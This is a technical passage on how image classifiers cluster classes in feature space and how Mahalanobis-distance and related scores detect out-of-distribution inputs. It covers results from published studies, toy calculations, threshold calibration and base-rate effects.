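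The features a network uses to recognize strawberries can differ from the human concept of a strawberry. Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017), in *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, examined an intermediate layer of GoogLeNet, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. The four filters most relevant to the strawberry class respond to red objects, dotted objects, objects with bumps, and triangular natural objects. Unripe strawberries and greyscale pictures of strawberries do not activate the filter for red, and the network often misclassifies them, although a person would still call them strawberries.

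### Building a similarity table from the means

We can also compare the class means with each other by computing the distance between every pair. To build a tree from these distances, we join the two closest classes, average their distances to each remaining class, and repeat. In the toy example, cat and dog join first, at a squared Mahalanobis distance of 16, and truck joins them at 104. Most people would draw the same tree, but with three classes, a random choice of the first pair would also be right one time in three.

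With more classes, we need a reference table to compare with the table of distances between clusters. Most studies use WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific and from which ImageNet takes its classes. The reference distance between two classes is the number of WordNet links between them. The correlation between the two tables, taken over all pairs of classes, measures how well they agree. Pairs that share a class are not independent, so an ordinary significance test would overstate the significance of the correlation. A safer test shuffles the class names in one table many times and counts how often the correlation is at least as high as with the real names.

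The distances between clusters can also be compared with a confusion table, which records how often the network labels test pictures of one class as another. If the classes are Gaussian with a tied covariance, close pairs must produce more errors, so agreement with the table supports the cluster model. This agreement is evidence about meaning only if the confusions make sense to people.

### How well the classes match human categories

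Classifiers usually confuse classes that are related in meaning. Alsallakh and colleagues sorted the confusion tables of publicly available ImageNet networks so that similar classes were adjacent. More than 98% of the errors fell within two blocks, one for natural objects and one for artefacts such as vehicles and devices. If the errors had been random, only about half would have stayed within the right block. Smaller blocks inside these two also matched WordNet's hierarchy, which the networks had not used in training.

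*Hypernym Bias* (Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin, 2025) sorted the 1,000 ImageNet classes into animals, artefacts and everything else, and used random groups of the same sizes as a control. A ResNet-50 chose the right class for 79% of pictures and the right broad group for 97.7%, so about 89% of its wrong answers were still in the right group, compared with about 41% for the random groups. The network reached 95% of its best accuracy on the broad groups after 6 passes through the data, compared with 64 passes for the random groups.

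They then compared the features with WordNet directly. They compressed the features to ten dimensions with UMAP, a method similar to t-SNE, and measured how often an image of one class has an image of another class within a given radius, averaged over many radii. This replaced the distances between class means. The correlation with WordNet rose quickly during the first five passes, peaked at about 0.6 in the middle of training and then declined. Even at the peak, WordNet accounted for only about 36% of the variation in the distances, so most of the variation had some other source.

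Filus and Żarski (2025), in *Inspecting Training Dynamics of Similarity Development in Supervised Vision Networks*, found a similar rise and fall in agreement with WordNet in six networks trained on Mini-ImageNet, a small subset of ImageNet. They built the table from the cosines between the final layer's weight vectors, which requires no images. The weights can replace the class means only if the two line up, which depends on the training algorithm. Agreement rose for about 25 passes and then fell slightly, while accuracy kept improving for 50 to 100. Four of the networks had almost the same accuracy but agreed with WordNet to different degrees.

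The level of agreement in that study is hard to interpret because Filus and Żarski rescaled both tables to the range 0 to 1 and took the cosine between them. Two tables of independent, uniformly random numbers would score 0.75 on this measure. Their analysis of errors is easier to interpret. For each true class, they ranked the other classes by WordNet similarity. Late in training, the wrongly predicted class was on average about a quarter of the way down the list, whereas a random guess would be about halfway.

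*Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) applies the same hierarchy to the boundaries between classes. It starts with a boundary such as beagle versus English foxhound, replaces the second class with ones further from the first in WordNet, and uses rank correlations to check whether the boundaries follow the hierarchy.

We cannot use agreement with WordNet to decide between the second and third readings, because related things tend to look alike. Alsallakh and colleagues found that classes often group together because they share a shape, pose or background, and that background matters for fishes. Some neurons that respond to wheeled vehicles also respond strongly to mammals, because the two share a pose. Pairs such as dolphin and shark, which look alike but are not closely related, would be a better test. Human judgements would also be a better reference than WordNet, which Filus and Żarski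 use in their place.

### Why similarity fades as the classes collapse

Neural collapse predicts the late decline. Once all class means are equally far apart, every entry in the similarity table is the same, so the table yields no tree and its correlation with any other table is undefined.

Real networks usually stop short of this, and a correlation may not show how close they have come. If we move the toy truck mean to (0, 3.5), the ordinary squared distance is 16 between cat and dog and 16.25 between truck and either animal. These distances are almost equal, but they still have a correlation of exactly 1 with any reference table that puts truck equally far from both animals and further from them than they are from each other. It therefore helps to report the range of the distances too. The choice of distance also matters, because the symmetry of collapse applies to ordinary distance. The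 squared Mahalanobis distances in this example are 16 and 53, since the clusters are not round.

Label smoothing pushes the scores of the wrong classes toward the same value. With ten classes and a smoothing of 0.1, the target probability is 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others. The softmax can match these targets only if the correct score exceeds every other score by the same amount, $\log(0.91/0.01)=4.5$. A picture of a poodle should then score no higher for another dog breed than for a fish. Without smoothing, training makes the correct score large but lets the wrong scores differ from one another.

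Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019) made the effect visible in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* by projecting features onto the plane through three classes' weight vectors in the final layer. For an ImageNet network, they chose toy poodle, miniature poodle and tench (a fish). Without smoothing, the two poodle classes lay close together, and individual poodle pictures varied continuously in their distance from the tench. With smoothing, the poodles lay along an arc at a constant distance from the tench weight vector. Smoothing had "virtually erased" the information about how much each poodle resembled a tench, yet accuracy was 80.9% both with and without it.

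They checked this by training small "student" networks to imitate the probabilities of a larger "teacher". The probabilities for the wrong classes help the student because they show what else a picture resembles. On handwritten digits, a teacher trained with label smoothing had a lower error rate than one trained without it (0.59% against 0.67%), but its student had a higher error rate than the other teacher's student (0.91% against 0.74%). The teacher without smoothing used dropout, so smoothing was not the only difference. In a more systematic test on CIFAR-10, students of smoothed teachers did no better than students trained with smoothing and no teacher, and sometimes did worse.

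*Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021) disputes part of this. It averages the predicted probabilities over all pictures of a class, for 100 ImageNet classes, and finds that smoothing preserves the relations between classes. The two findings are compatible because Müller and colleagues looked at differences between individual poodles, which averaging over the class removes. Label smoothing probably erases more of the similarity between single images and other classes than of the similarity between class means.

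### Subclasses hidden behind one mean

Suppose we merge the toy cats and dogs into one class, "pet". Its mean is (0, 0) and its variances are 5 and 0.25. The most typical pet would be a picture at (0, 0), with a squared distance of zero, but there are no pictures there. An average cat, at (2, 0), has a squared distance of 0.8. We cannot tell from the mean and covariance that the class has two parts, because a single elongated cloud could have the same ones.

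The covariance even adapts to hide the gap. If two equally large subclasses share a covariance $\Sigma$ and their means differ by $\delta$, the merged class has the covariance

$$\Sigma_{\text{merged}}=\Sigma+\tfrac14\,\delta\delta^\top$$

Measured with this covariance, the squared distance between the two subclass means is always below 4, however far apart they are. For cats and dogs it falls from 16 to 3.2. (A covariance tied across many classes changes much less when one class has two parts.)

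To find subclasses, we have to look at individual images. Alsallakh and colleagues computed the correlation between the network's responses to each pair of mushroom pictures and sorted the resulting table, which showed blocks for different kinds, such as red mushrooms. The network can still classify all these kinds correctly because its last layers can combine different features into one score for "mushroom".

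Subclasses can remain distinct even when the features appear to have collapsed. Yang and colleagues merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five pairs of unrelated classes, such as airplane with dog and cat with ship, and trained a ResNet-18 on the five labels. The training features collapsed into five clusters by the usual measures, but each cluster consisted of two smaller ones that matched the original classes and were still there after 1,000 passes through the data.

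To measure how much information remained, the researchers split each of the five clusters in two without using the original labels, then trained a linear classifier on the ten resulting groups. The classifier reached over 93% accuracy on the original ten-class test set, about the same as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. The procedure relied on knowing that each cluster had two parts, and the researchers matched the groups to the class names to maximize accuracy. The result is still striking because the network had never received a label that distinguished an airplane from a dog. It is compatible with collapse because the tiny spread within a cluster can still have a clear structure.

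How much of the subclass structure survives depends on how different the subclasses are. When Yang and colleagues trained on the 20 official groups of CIFAR-100, each with five related classes, bicycles and motorcycles overlapped, and so did crabs and lobsters. Buses, pickup trucks and trains stayed apart from the bicycles and motorcycles. When the groups were random, the five classes within each separated much better. The architecture also matters, since the subclass structure appeared in ResNet and DenseNet networks trained on the five CIFAR-10 pairs, but not in VGG.

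Ordinary classes may also have several parts. *Neural Representations Reveal Distinct Modes of Class Fitting in Residual Convolutional Networks* (Jamroż and Kurdziel, 2023) studied ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 networks trained on CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet. It fitted each class with a mixture of Gaussians, without fixing the number of components in advance, and computed the average log-density of the class's training images. The classes fell into two widely separated groups. Images in the high-density group were no closer together on average than in the other group, but their distribution was much further from a simple Gaussian. The paper concluded that these high-density classes probably consist of several compact, separate components.

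This explanation is plausible but not certain. The simple Gaussian in the comparison had no correlations between features, so a single flat, tilted cloud would also differ greatly from it and have a high density. A single Gaussian with a full covariance could describe such a cloud well. Jamroż and Kurdziel found more components in the high-density classes, but they consider the counts too unreliable to report.

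They also found that the network memorised images from the high-density classes more than images from the upper end of the low-density group. By their measure, an image is memorised if the network labels it correctly only when it was in the training set. This finding fits the idea of small subgroups, each with too few examples for the network to learn a general rule. The two groups of classes did not appear in the first half of the network or in a convolutional network without residual connections.

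### Clusters that form around an artefact

Some subclasses share something that has nothing to do with the object. Researchers call a network that relies on such a clue a "Clever Hans" predictor, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its examiner's body language. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, searched ImageNet for these clues as follows:

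1. Take all images of one class and compute a heatmap for each, which shows how much each pixel contributed to the class score.
2. Link each heatmap to the ones most similar to it, and divide the resulting graph into clusters.
3. Score how well the clusters separate, using the ratio of between-cluster to within-cluster scatter, and rank the classes by this score.
4. Have a person inspect the most separate clusters in the highest-ranked classes.

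For a VGG-16 network, one cluster in the class "garbage truck" consisted of pictures with the same watermark, and the heatmaps showed that the watermark raised the score. In the class "stole", a kind of shawl, the heatmaps for a cluster of shop mannequins had high values on the mannequins' heads. The images in these clusters are correctly labelled, so test accuracy does not reveal these effects if the test images have the same watermarks and mannequins.

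The last step needs a person because separate clusters are often harmless. For "swimming trunks", the two most distinct clusters showed good examples of the class. Only the third, which showed bare male torsos, looked like a misleading clue.

The method clusters heatmaps instead of feature vectors, and an experiment by Anders and colleagues suggests why that helps. They added a small grey patch to 25% of the airplane pictures in CIFAR-10 and trained a simple network. They then scored each airplane by its squared deviation from the class mean along the direction of largest variance in the class covariance. This score did not separate airplanes with the patch from the others (AUROC of about 0.5). When they instead put the patch on pictures of all kinds and relabelled those as airplanes, the AUROC was 1.0. The relabelled pictures, such as those of frogs, lack the features of an airplane, which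 an airplane with a patch still has.

The patch may still have shifted the features, because the score used only one direction and the shift may be along another. If we know which pictures contain a suspected artefact, we can find the direction of the shift by subtracting the mean features of the pictures without it from the mean features of those with it. We can then paste the watermark onto pictures of other objects to test whether it moves their features towards the garbage-truck cluster.

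### When a new dog breed is new in meaning

Whether a picture is a semantic shift depends on the classes the network was trained on. A network trained on 100 classes, one of which is "dog", has to tell dogs from ice cream and trucks, but nothing in its training requires it to tell a beagle from a collie. Even if there were no beagles among the training dogs, a picture of a beagle is not a semantic shift for this network, because "dog" is the correct label. The same picture is a semantic shift for a network trained on separate breeds that did not include beagles, because none of its labels is correct.

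Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic or Covariate?*, compared the two situations using the dog classes in ImageNet, of which they count 126. They trained one ResNet-18 on 100 of these breeds as separate classes. For another, they merged the same 100 breeds into one class and added 99 classes of other objects. They then tested whether various scores could distinguish the 26 unused breeds from the 100 known ones, and, for the second network, new objects from known objects. Three of the ten scores gave these AUROCs:

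| Score | Separate breeds: new breeds | Merged breeds: new breeds | Merged breeds: new objects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax confidence | 73.2% | 50.8% | 82.4% |
| A variant of Mahalanobis distance | 75.4% | 48.4% | 81.1% |
| Nearest neighbours | 74.1% | 50.0% | 77.4% |

Merging the breeds reduced the detection of new breeds to chance, although the network still detected new objects fairly well. Longer training did not help, and the AUROC of the tracked score stayed at around 50% throughout.

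To explain this, Long and colleagues define the "semantic space" of a classifier as all directions that are combinations of differences between its class means. They prove that a trained linear classifier's scores don't depend on any other direction if the classes are round Gaussians with equal spread and two further simplifying assumptions hold. With only the toy cats and dogs, the semantic space is the first feature, so a new class centred on (2, 5) would get the same scores as cats.

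They conclude that no method added to a finished classifier can detect such a class. This holds for methods that use only the classifier's scores, but a method that measures distance in feature space can still detect it. The squared Mahalanobis distance from (2, 5) to the cat mean is $25/0.25=100$. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why the Mahalanobis variant and nearest neighbours also failed. More likely, the earlier layers had stopped separating the breeds. A t-SNE plot of the merged network's features supports this, with known and new breeds mixed together.

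This can be reconciled with the CIFAR-10 experiment, in which merged classes remained almost perfectly separable. Airplanes and dogs share few visual features, so a network that must recognise "airplane or dog" needs features for both, whereas features that all dogs share are enough to recognise "dog". The overlap between bicycles and motorcycles in CIFAR-100 also fits this explanation.

The experiments also tested different things. Even where every score is at chance, the features may contain some information about breed. We could check by training a linear classifier on the frozen features with breed labels and testing it on new pictures.

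### What a mean and a covariance can support

The means and covariances of held-out images describe the position and spread of each class in feature space. For example, they can show that a network places cats closer to dogs than to trucks, or that pictures of dogs vary most along a particular direction. These findings apply only to the network, images and distance measure used.

To establish what a cluster stands for, we need pictures that show the object without its usual accompaniments, and the accompaniments without the object. Before claiming that a class forms a single group, we should check that several Gaussians do not describe its held-out images clearly better than one. Neither kind of fit identifies what a direction represents, so we need pictures labeled for a property before we can call a direction "breed" or "watermark". Even a direction that predicts the property may not influence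 the network's decision. We can test whether the property does by changing it in the picture and measuring how the class scores respond.

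## Scoring a new input by its distance to the clusters

To detect unfamiliar inputs with the class means and the tied covariance, we need a rule for rejecting inputs. The basic rule rejects an input if its distance to the clusters exceeds a threshold. Most later variants change how the distance is measured, but in practice the choice of threshold and the rarity of unfamiliar inputs matter at least as much.

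### The detection score

To score a new picture, the detector computes its feature vector $z$, measures the squared Mahalanobis distance to every class mean, and keeps the smallest:

$$D_{\min}^2(z)=\min_c D_c^2(z)$$

It flags the picture if this value exceeds a threshold. (Papers usually put a minus sign in front, so that a higher score means a more normal input.)

Suppose the toy network receives two new pictures, at (2, 2) and (4, 0). Both are at an ordinary distance of 2 from the cat mean, but their squared Mahalanobis distances differ:

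| Picture | To cat | To dog | To truck | Smallest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (2, 2) | 16 | 32 | 40 | 16 |
| (4, 0) | 4 | 36 | 116 | 4 |

If the clusters are Gaussian and there are two features, a fraction $e^{-t/2}$ of each class has a squared distance from its own mean greater than $t$. A threshold of 5.99 therefore accepts 95% of each class, and the detector flags only the picture at (2, 2). That picture is four standard deviations from the cat mean in the second feature, while the other picture is two standard deviations away in the first.

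Softmax confidence would miss the picture at (2, 2), because the Gaussian softmax gives it a probability of more than 99.9% for cat. Conversely, a picture at (0, 0), halfway between cat and dog, has a confidence of only 50%, but the detector accepts it because its squared distance to either mean is 4. Low confidence means that a picture fits two or more classes about equally well, whereas a large distance means that it fits none of them.

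### The experiment that made the method popular

Lee and colleagues introduced this score in 2018 with two refinements. First, the detector computes the distance after every block of layers, using separate means and a separate covariance for each block, and takes a weighted sum of the results. Second, before the final scoring, it changes every pixel of the input by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction lowers the distance to the nearest class. Lee and colleagues found that this adjustment can separate normal from off-distribution pictures more clearly.

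Their best-known test used a 34-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with the house numbers of SVHN as off-distribution inputs. They set each threshold to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 test pictures and counted how many SVHN pictures the detector caught:

| Score | SVHN pictures caught | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax confidence | 32.5% | 89.9% |
| ODIN | 86.6% | 96.7% |
| Distance, final features only | 54.5% | 93.9% |
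| Distance with input adjustment | 92.3% | 98.3% |
| Distance over all layers | 91.5% | 98.4% |
| Distance with both refinements | 96.4% | 99.1% |

ODIN is a score based on softmax confidence that also adjusts the input. The plain distance detected far more house numbers than softmax confidence did, but fewer than ODIN. With either refinement, the distance detected more than ODIN.

The refinements need tuning, and Lee and colleagues tuned them on 1,000 pictures from CIFAR-10 and 1,000 from SVHN. They learned the layer weights with a logistic regression that separated the two groups, so the detector was fitted to examples of what it was supposed to find. When they replaced the SVHN pictures in the tuning set with CIFAR-10 pictures altered slightly to mislead the network, the share of SVHN pictures caught fell from 96.4% to 75.8%. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, it fell from 91.9% to 41.9%.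 Both lower figures are still well above those for softmax confidence, which caught 32.5% and 20.3% without tuning.

A detector tuned on one kind of off-distribution picture can also fail on another. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, tuned the full method on SVHN and tested it on LSUN, a collection of scenes. For the CIFAR-100 ResNet, the AUROC was 43.4%, which is worse than chance, compared with 98.2% after tuning on LSUN itself. A high published score for this method is therefore weak evidence of how well it detects unfamiliar inputs of an unknown kind, unless the paper also states which pictures were used for tuning.

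### Why the distance works

Kamoi and Kobayashi found that on SVHN, Lee and colleagues' score mostly uses information that the classifier doesn't use. Lee and colleagues had derived the score from the link between Gaussian classes and the softmax, which suggests that it would use the same information as the classifier.

A linear classifier on the features of a CIFAR-10 ResNet reached 94.1% accuracy using only the 9 directions, out of 512, along which the training features vary most. This matched its accuracy with all 512. With the other 503 directions it reached only 20.5%, but those directions were enough for detection. When a single Gaussian was fitted to all the training features without using the labels, the distance to its mean along those 503 directions alone gave an AUROC of 93.9% for SVHN, the same as the full score with ten class means.

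Small deviations along the low-variance directions count heavily, because the distance divides by the variance. Kamoi and Kobayashi found that the SVHN features also varied more than the CIFAR-10 features in these directions. When they used only the nine directions with the largest variance around the class means, the AUROC dropped to 88.1%, slightly below the 89.3% for ordinary distance.

One cluster for the whole training set did as well on SVHN as the class clusters, so the success there is weak evidence for class clusters. This also suggests that distance and softmax-based scores could complement each other. Kamoi and Kobayashi added ODIN to the full distance method, tuned both on SVHN and tested them on LSUN. The AUROC rose from 86.1% to 98.4% for the CIFAR-10 ResNet, but only from 43.4% to 51.9% for the CIFAR-100 ResNet.

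### Relative Mahalanobis distance

House numbers are far from the training distribution, and the explanation changes for inputs closer to it. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, used CIFAR-10 pictures as off-distribution inputs for a network trained on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 pictures had clearly larger distances than CIFAR-100 pictures only along the 120 directions with the most variance. The two sets had similar distances along the other directions, which contributed so much to the total that they hid the difference.

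As a rough example, with 512 Gaussian features, the squared distance from ordinary pictures to their own class mean averages 512, with a standard deviation of 32. If a new class lies 5.5 standard deviations from the nearest mean along one direction and is otherwise ordinary, its squared distance increases by about 30, less than one standard deviation of that distance.

Ren and colleagues remove the shared part by subtracting a second distance. They fit one Gaussian to all training vectors, ignoring the labels, with mean $\hat\mu_0$ and covariance $\hat\Sigma_0$, and define the relative Mahalanobis distance as

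$$D_{\mathrm{rel}}^2(z)=D_{\min}^2(z)-(z-\hat\mu_0)^\top\hat\Sigma_0^{-1}(z-\hat\mu_0)$$

The relative distance is, apart from a constant and a factor of two, the logarithm of how much more probable the vector is under the overall Gaussian than under the best-fitting class. In the toy example, the overall mean is (0, 1.67) and the overall variances are 3.67 and 5.81. The squared distance to the overall mean is 1.1 for the picture at (2, 2) and 4.8 for the one at (4, 0), so their relative distances are about 14.9 and −0.8. Negative values are normal because a typical cat picture fits the cat cluster much better than it fits the whole dataset.

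The AUROCs for networks trained from scratch were:

| Training data and off-distribution data | Mahalanobis | Relative | Softmax confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 74.9% | 81.0% | 80.1% |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 88.5% | 89.7% | 89.3% |
| Genomic sequences | 53.1% | 69.0% | 66.5% |

The relative distance beat the plain distance every time, but on images it beat softmax confidence by less than one point. It was also more stable during training. On the genomic data, the plain distance's AUROC reached 66.2% early on and then fell to 53.1%, even though the network's test accuracy was still rising.

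The advantage of the relative distance depends on the features. With a vision transformer that had not been trained on CIFAR-100, subtracting the second distance raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10 pictures from 67.2% to 79.9%. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, the plain distance reached 94.4% and the relative one 93.1%. Ren and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning removes most of the features that are irrelevant to the classes, which leaves little to subtract. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) also reports that the plain distance performs poorly on near inputs, and finds that adjusting the covariance improves both distances.

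One drawback of the relative distance is that it subtracts the distance to the overall mean, which Kamoi and Kobayashi found was itself a good detector of house numbers. Suppose the toy network had a third feature with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in every class. A picture at (2, 0, 10) would have a squared distance of 100 to the cat mean, and its squared distance to the overall mean would be 100 larger than the cat mean's. The two cancel, so the picture would have the same relative distance as the cat mean and would count as equally normal. A user who expects both near and far inputs could compute both distances and set a threshold for each.

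### Distance to the nearest neighbours

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) divides every vector by its length, then scores an input by its Euclidean distance to the $k$-th nearest training vector, with $k=50$ for CIFAR-10 and $k=200$ for CIFAR-100. In the toy example, without dividing by length, the squared distance to the second-nearest training vector is 3.25 for the picture at (2, 2) and 1.25 for the one at (4, 0). Mahalanobis distance gives the same order, because the training cats are spread out along the first feature.

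With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, nearest neighbours had an average FPR95 of 29.2%, compared with 37.9% for Mahalanobis distance. The average hides large differences between test sets:

| Off-distribution data | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 9.2% | 28.0% |
| LSUN (scenes) | 67.7% | 18.5% |
| iSUN (scenes) | 6.0% | 24.7% |
| Textures | 23.2% | 26.7% |
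| Places365 (scenes) | 83.5% | 47.8% |

Mahalanobis distance was better on three of the five sets, but so much worse on the other two that it was worse on average. The better choice depends on whether the expected inputs are more like house numbers or scenes.

Ghosal and colleagues found a clearer advantage for nearest neighbours with a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10. On far inputs, the FPR95 was 18.5% for nearest neighbours and 44.6% for Mahalanobis distance. On near inputs, it was 58.3% for nearest neighbours, 64.7% for the softmax confidence baseline and 87.7% for Mahalanobis distance, so Mahalanobis distance did worse than the baseline there.

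Changing the training helped more than changing the score. Sun and colleagues also trained their ResNet-18 with a contrastive loss, which pulls the vectors of each class together and pushes different classes apart. The average FPR95 fell to 11.1% for nearest neighbours and was 16.5% for a Mahalanobis detector on the same features. Ghosal and colleagues trained their classifier so that each class score depends on only a subset of the features, which lowered the FPR95 of nearest neighbours on CIFAR-100 from 47.2% to 31.3%. Both changes are made during training, so they can't be applied to a finished classifier.

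### Using the distances to all classes

The basic score keeps the smallest distance and discards the others. *MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) uses the rest as well. Kim and Yoon observed that a normal picture is usually close to one class mean and about equally far from all the others, while an off-distribution picture has no such clear minimum. The variance of the distances across classes is therefore higher for normal pictures, and they add it to the score:

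$$S(z)=-D_{\min}^2(z)+\alpha\,\mathrm{Var}_c\big[D_c^2(z)\big]$$

Here a higher score means a more normal input, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the variance. In the toy example, the variance is about 100 for the picture at (2, 2) and about 2,200 for the one at (4, 0), so it ranks the two pictures the same way the distance does.

The variance can also be high for an input that is far from every cluster. A picture at (20, 0) has squared distances of 324, 484 and 500 to the class means. Their variance is about 6,300, three times the variance at the cat mean. With $\alpha=0.1$, this picture would get a more normal score than the cat mean itself. *MahaVar* limits the problem by dividing every feature vector by its length, so no vector can be arbitrarily far from the clusters.

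The theory behind the variance term assumes a partial form of neural collapse. Every feature vector must lie within $\varepsilon$ of its class mean, and the $C$ class means must have the symmetric arrangement, with the same distance $K$ between any two and $\varepsilon<K/2$. If $\varepsilon$ is zero, a normal picture has one squared distance of 0 and $C-1$ squared distances of $K^2$, so their variance is

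$$\frac{(C-1)K^4}{C^2}$$

The first theorem in *MahaVar* shows that the variance stays close to this value when $\varepsilon$ is small. With 1,000 classes and $\varepsilon=K/4$, the variance is at least 42% of this value.

The second theorem gives a condition under which an off-distribution input must have a lower variance than every normal input. The theorem applies to vectors that have been centred and scaled to length 1, and the condition is that the input is nearly perpendicular to all class means. This is very strict. With 1,000 fully collapsed classes, the cosine between the input and each class mean must be at most 0.032 in absolute value. Even a random direction in the 2,048-dimensional space of a ResNet-50 would exceed this limit for about 150 of the means.

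If the means have the symmetric arrangement and length $R$, the variance for any vector of length 1 is $4R^2\rho/(C-1)$, where $\rho$ is the squared length of the part of the vector that lies in the space spanned by the class means. The variance term therefore measures how much of a vector lies in directions that distinguish the classes. For a random direction, $\rho$ averages 0.49 with a ResNet-50, since the means span 999 of 2,048 dimensions. With a ViT-B, which has only 768 features, the means can span the whole space, and $\rho$ is then 1 for every input. Adding the variance raised AUROC by 1.2 points for the ResNet-50 and 0.3 for the ViT-B, which fits this difference. The Swin-B result fits less well, since the gain was also 1.2 points although $\rho$ would average 0.98 for random directions.

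Kim and Yoon tested the score with the OpenOOD benchmark. The ImageNet figures are averages over the three networks:

| Score | ImageNet AUROC | ImageNet FPR95 | CIFAR-100 AUROC | CIFAR-10 AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax confidence | 80.8% | 66.4% | 78.7% | 89.9% |
| Nearest neighbours | 83.4% | 63.1% | 78.4% | 91.8% |
| Mahalanobis | 80.2% | 62.9% | 66.9% | 88.1% |
| Mahalanobis, vectors scaled to length 1 | 87.8% | 47.4% | 82.8% | 90.8% |
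| *MahaVar* | 88.6% | 44.7% | 83.8% | 91.1% |

Of the 17 scores in the main comparison, *MahaVar* had the best averages on ImageNet and CIFAR-100. Most of its advantage over the plain distance comes from scaling the vectors, and the variance adds about one more point. The variance alone is a poor detector, with an AUROC of 59.9% on ImageNet. Even the full score accepted nearly half of the off-distribution pictures at the usual threshold, and 59% of those in NINCO.

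The weight $\alpha$ also needs tuning, which Kim and Yoon did on off-distribution validation pictures. This is much less tuning than the original method needs, since there is only one number to choose. They also tried a ratio-based version without this weight, which did slightly better than the tuned version on a ResNet-50 (88.4% against 88.2%).

### No score is best everywhere

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared 22 scores on a convolutional network (VGG-13) trained from scratch in three ways and on a fine-tuned vision transformer. They used four training sets of small images and sorted the off-distribution sets into near, middle and far by their distance from the training data in CLIP's feature space. For each setting, they identified the scores that were statistically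 tied with the best.

With the convolutional network, the best detection scores for inputs near the training distribution were mostly computed from the logits, such as the largest logit. For inputs further away, scores based on the geometry of the features, such as the angle to a class mean or the distance to a decision boundary, did better. With the transformer, many of the best scores measured how much of a feature vector is lost when it is projected onto the main directions of the training data.

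Mahalanobis distance was rarely among the best scores in either case. Scaling the vectors to length 1 improved it in 93% of the comparisons with VGG-13 and 61% of those with the transformer, but rarely by enough to put it in the top group. On ImageNet models, the scaled version was the best score in 34% of comparisons, more often than any other, while the plain version was best in 6%. Results on small images are therefore unreliable for predicting results on large ones, which may explain why papers disagree so much about the method.

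Projecting the VGG-13 features onto their main directions before scoring improved the plain Mahalanobis distance in 50 of 64 comparisons. This is hard to reconcile with Kamoi and Kobayashi's finding that the minor directions contain the information useful for detection. Most likely, those directions contain both useful differences and badly estimated variances, and the balance depends on the network and the test set.

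Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also tried to predict which scores would work from the training features alone. They measured eight aspects of neural collapse, fitted a model on VGG-13 networks, and used it to shortlist scores for each of a group of ResNet-18 networks. The best score on the shortlist came 55% to 80% closer to the best possible score than the strongest single fixed choice did. That comparison favors the shortlists, because each had about eight scores and a user wouldn't know which was best. Against random shortlists of the same size, the improvement was 36% for near and middle inputs and 65% for far ones. On ImageNet models and fine-tuned transformers, the shortlists were about as good as random ones.

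### Setting the threshold

The threshold of 5.99 in the toy example came from a Gaussian formula. For a real network, it's much safer to set the threshold on held-out images from the known classes, because the formula assumes Gaussian clusters and an accurate covariance. With many features, even small errors in the covariance matter. Suppose the features of new images from the known classes have 20% more variance than those of the training images in every direction. With two features, the share of these new images above the 95% threshold rises from 5% to 8%. With 512 features, the threshold is 566, but the average squared distance of the new images is 614, and the detector would flag about 90% of them.

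To set the threshold empirically, we score $N$ held-out images of the known classes that played no part in training or fitting, and sort their distances. For a false-alarm rate of at most $\alpha$, the threshold is the

$$\lceil(1-\alpha)(N+1)\rceil\text{-th smallest distance}$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. This rule comes from conformal prediction, a family of methods that need no assumption about the shape of the distribution. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), for example, uses it to calibrate a detector. With 1,000 held-out images and a target of 5%, the threshold is the 951st smallest distance. If a new image comes from the same distribution, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only in the last 50 of them, so the probability of a false alarm is 50/1,001,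 just under 5%.

That figure is an average over all the sets of held-out images we might have drawn. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) points out that it does not guarantee the rate for the particular set we used. With 1,000 images, the actual rate typically lies between 3.6% and 6.4%. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) therefore uses a stricter rule that keeps the rate below the target with a chosen probability. In this example, taking the 960th smallest distance instead of the 951st gives a 90% chance that the false-alarm rate is at most 5%.

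Neither rule gives an estimate of how many off-distribution inputs the detector will catch. Both also stop working if normal inputs change after calibration, for example because of a new camera.

### How many alarms are right

Suppose one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector flags 80% of unfamiliar inputs and 5% of normal ones. Out of 100,000 inputs, 100 are unfamiliar, and the detector flags 80 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 normal inputs. Only 80 of the 5,075 flagged inputs, or about 1.6%, are unfamiliar.

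If one input in ten were unfamiliar, the same detector, with the same AUROC and FPR95, would be right in 64% of its alarms.

If one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.08% for half of the alarms to be correct, with the detector still catching 80% of the unfamiliar inputs. A benchmark that sets the threshold at 5% false alarms doesn't test whether a detector can do this. Setting a threshold for the lower rate also takes more data, because the rule above needs at least 1,249 held-out images.

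Whether 1.6% is acceptable depends on how alarms are handled. It may be fine if an alarm only sends a picture to a slower model, but a person who has to review 63 alarms to find one real case may soon stop looking carefully.

### A detector for damaged tissue

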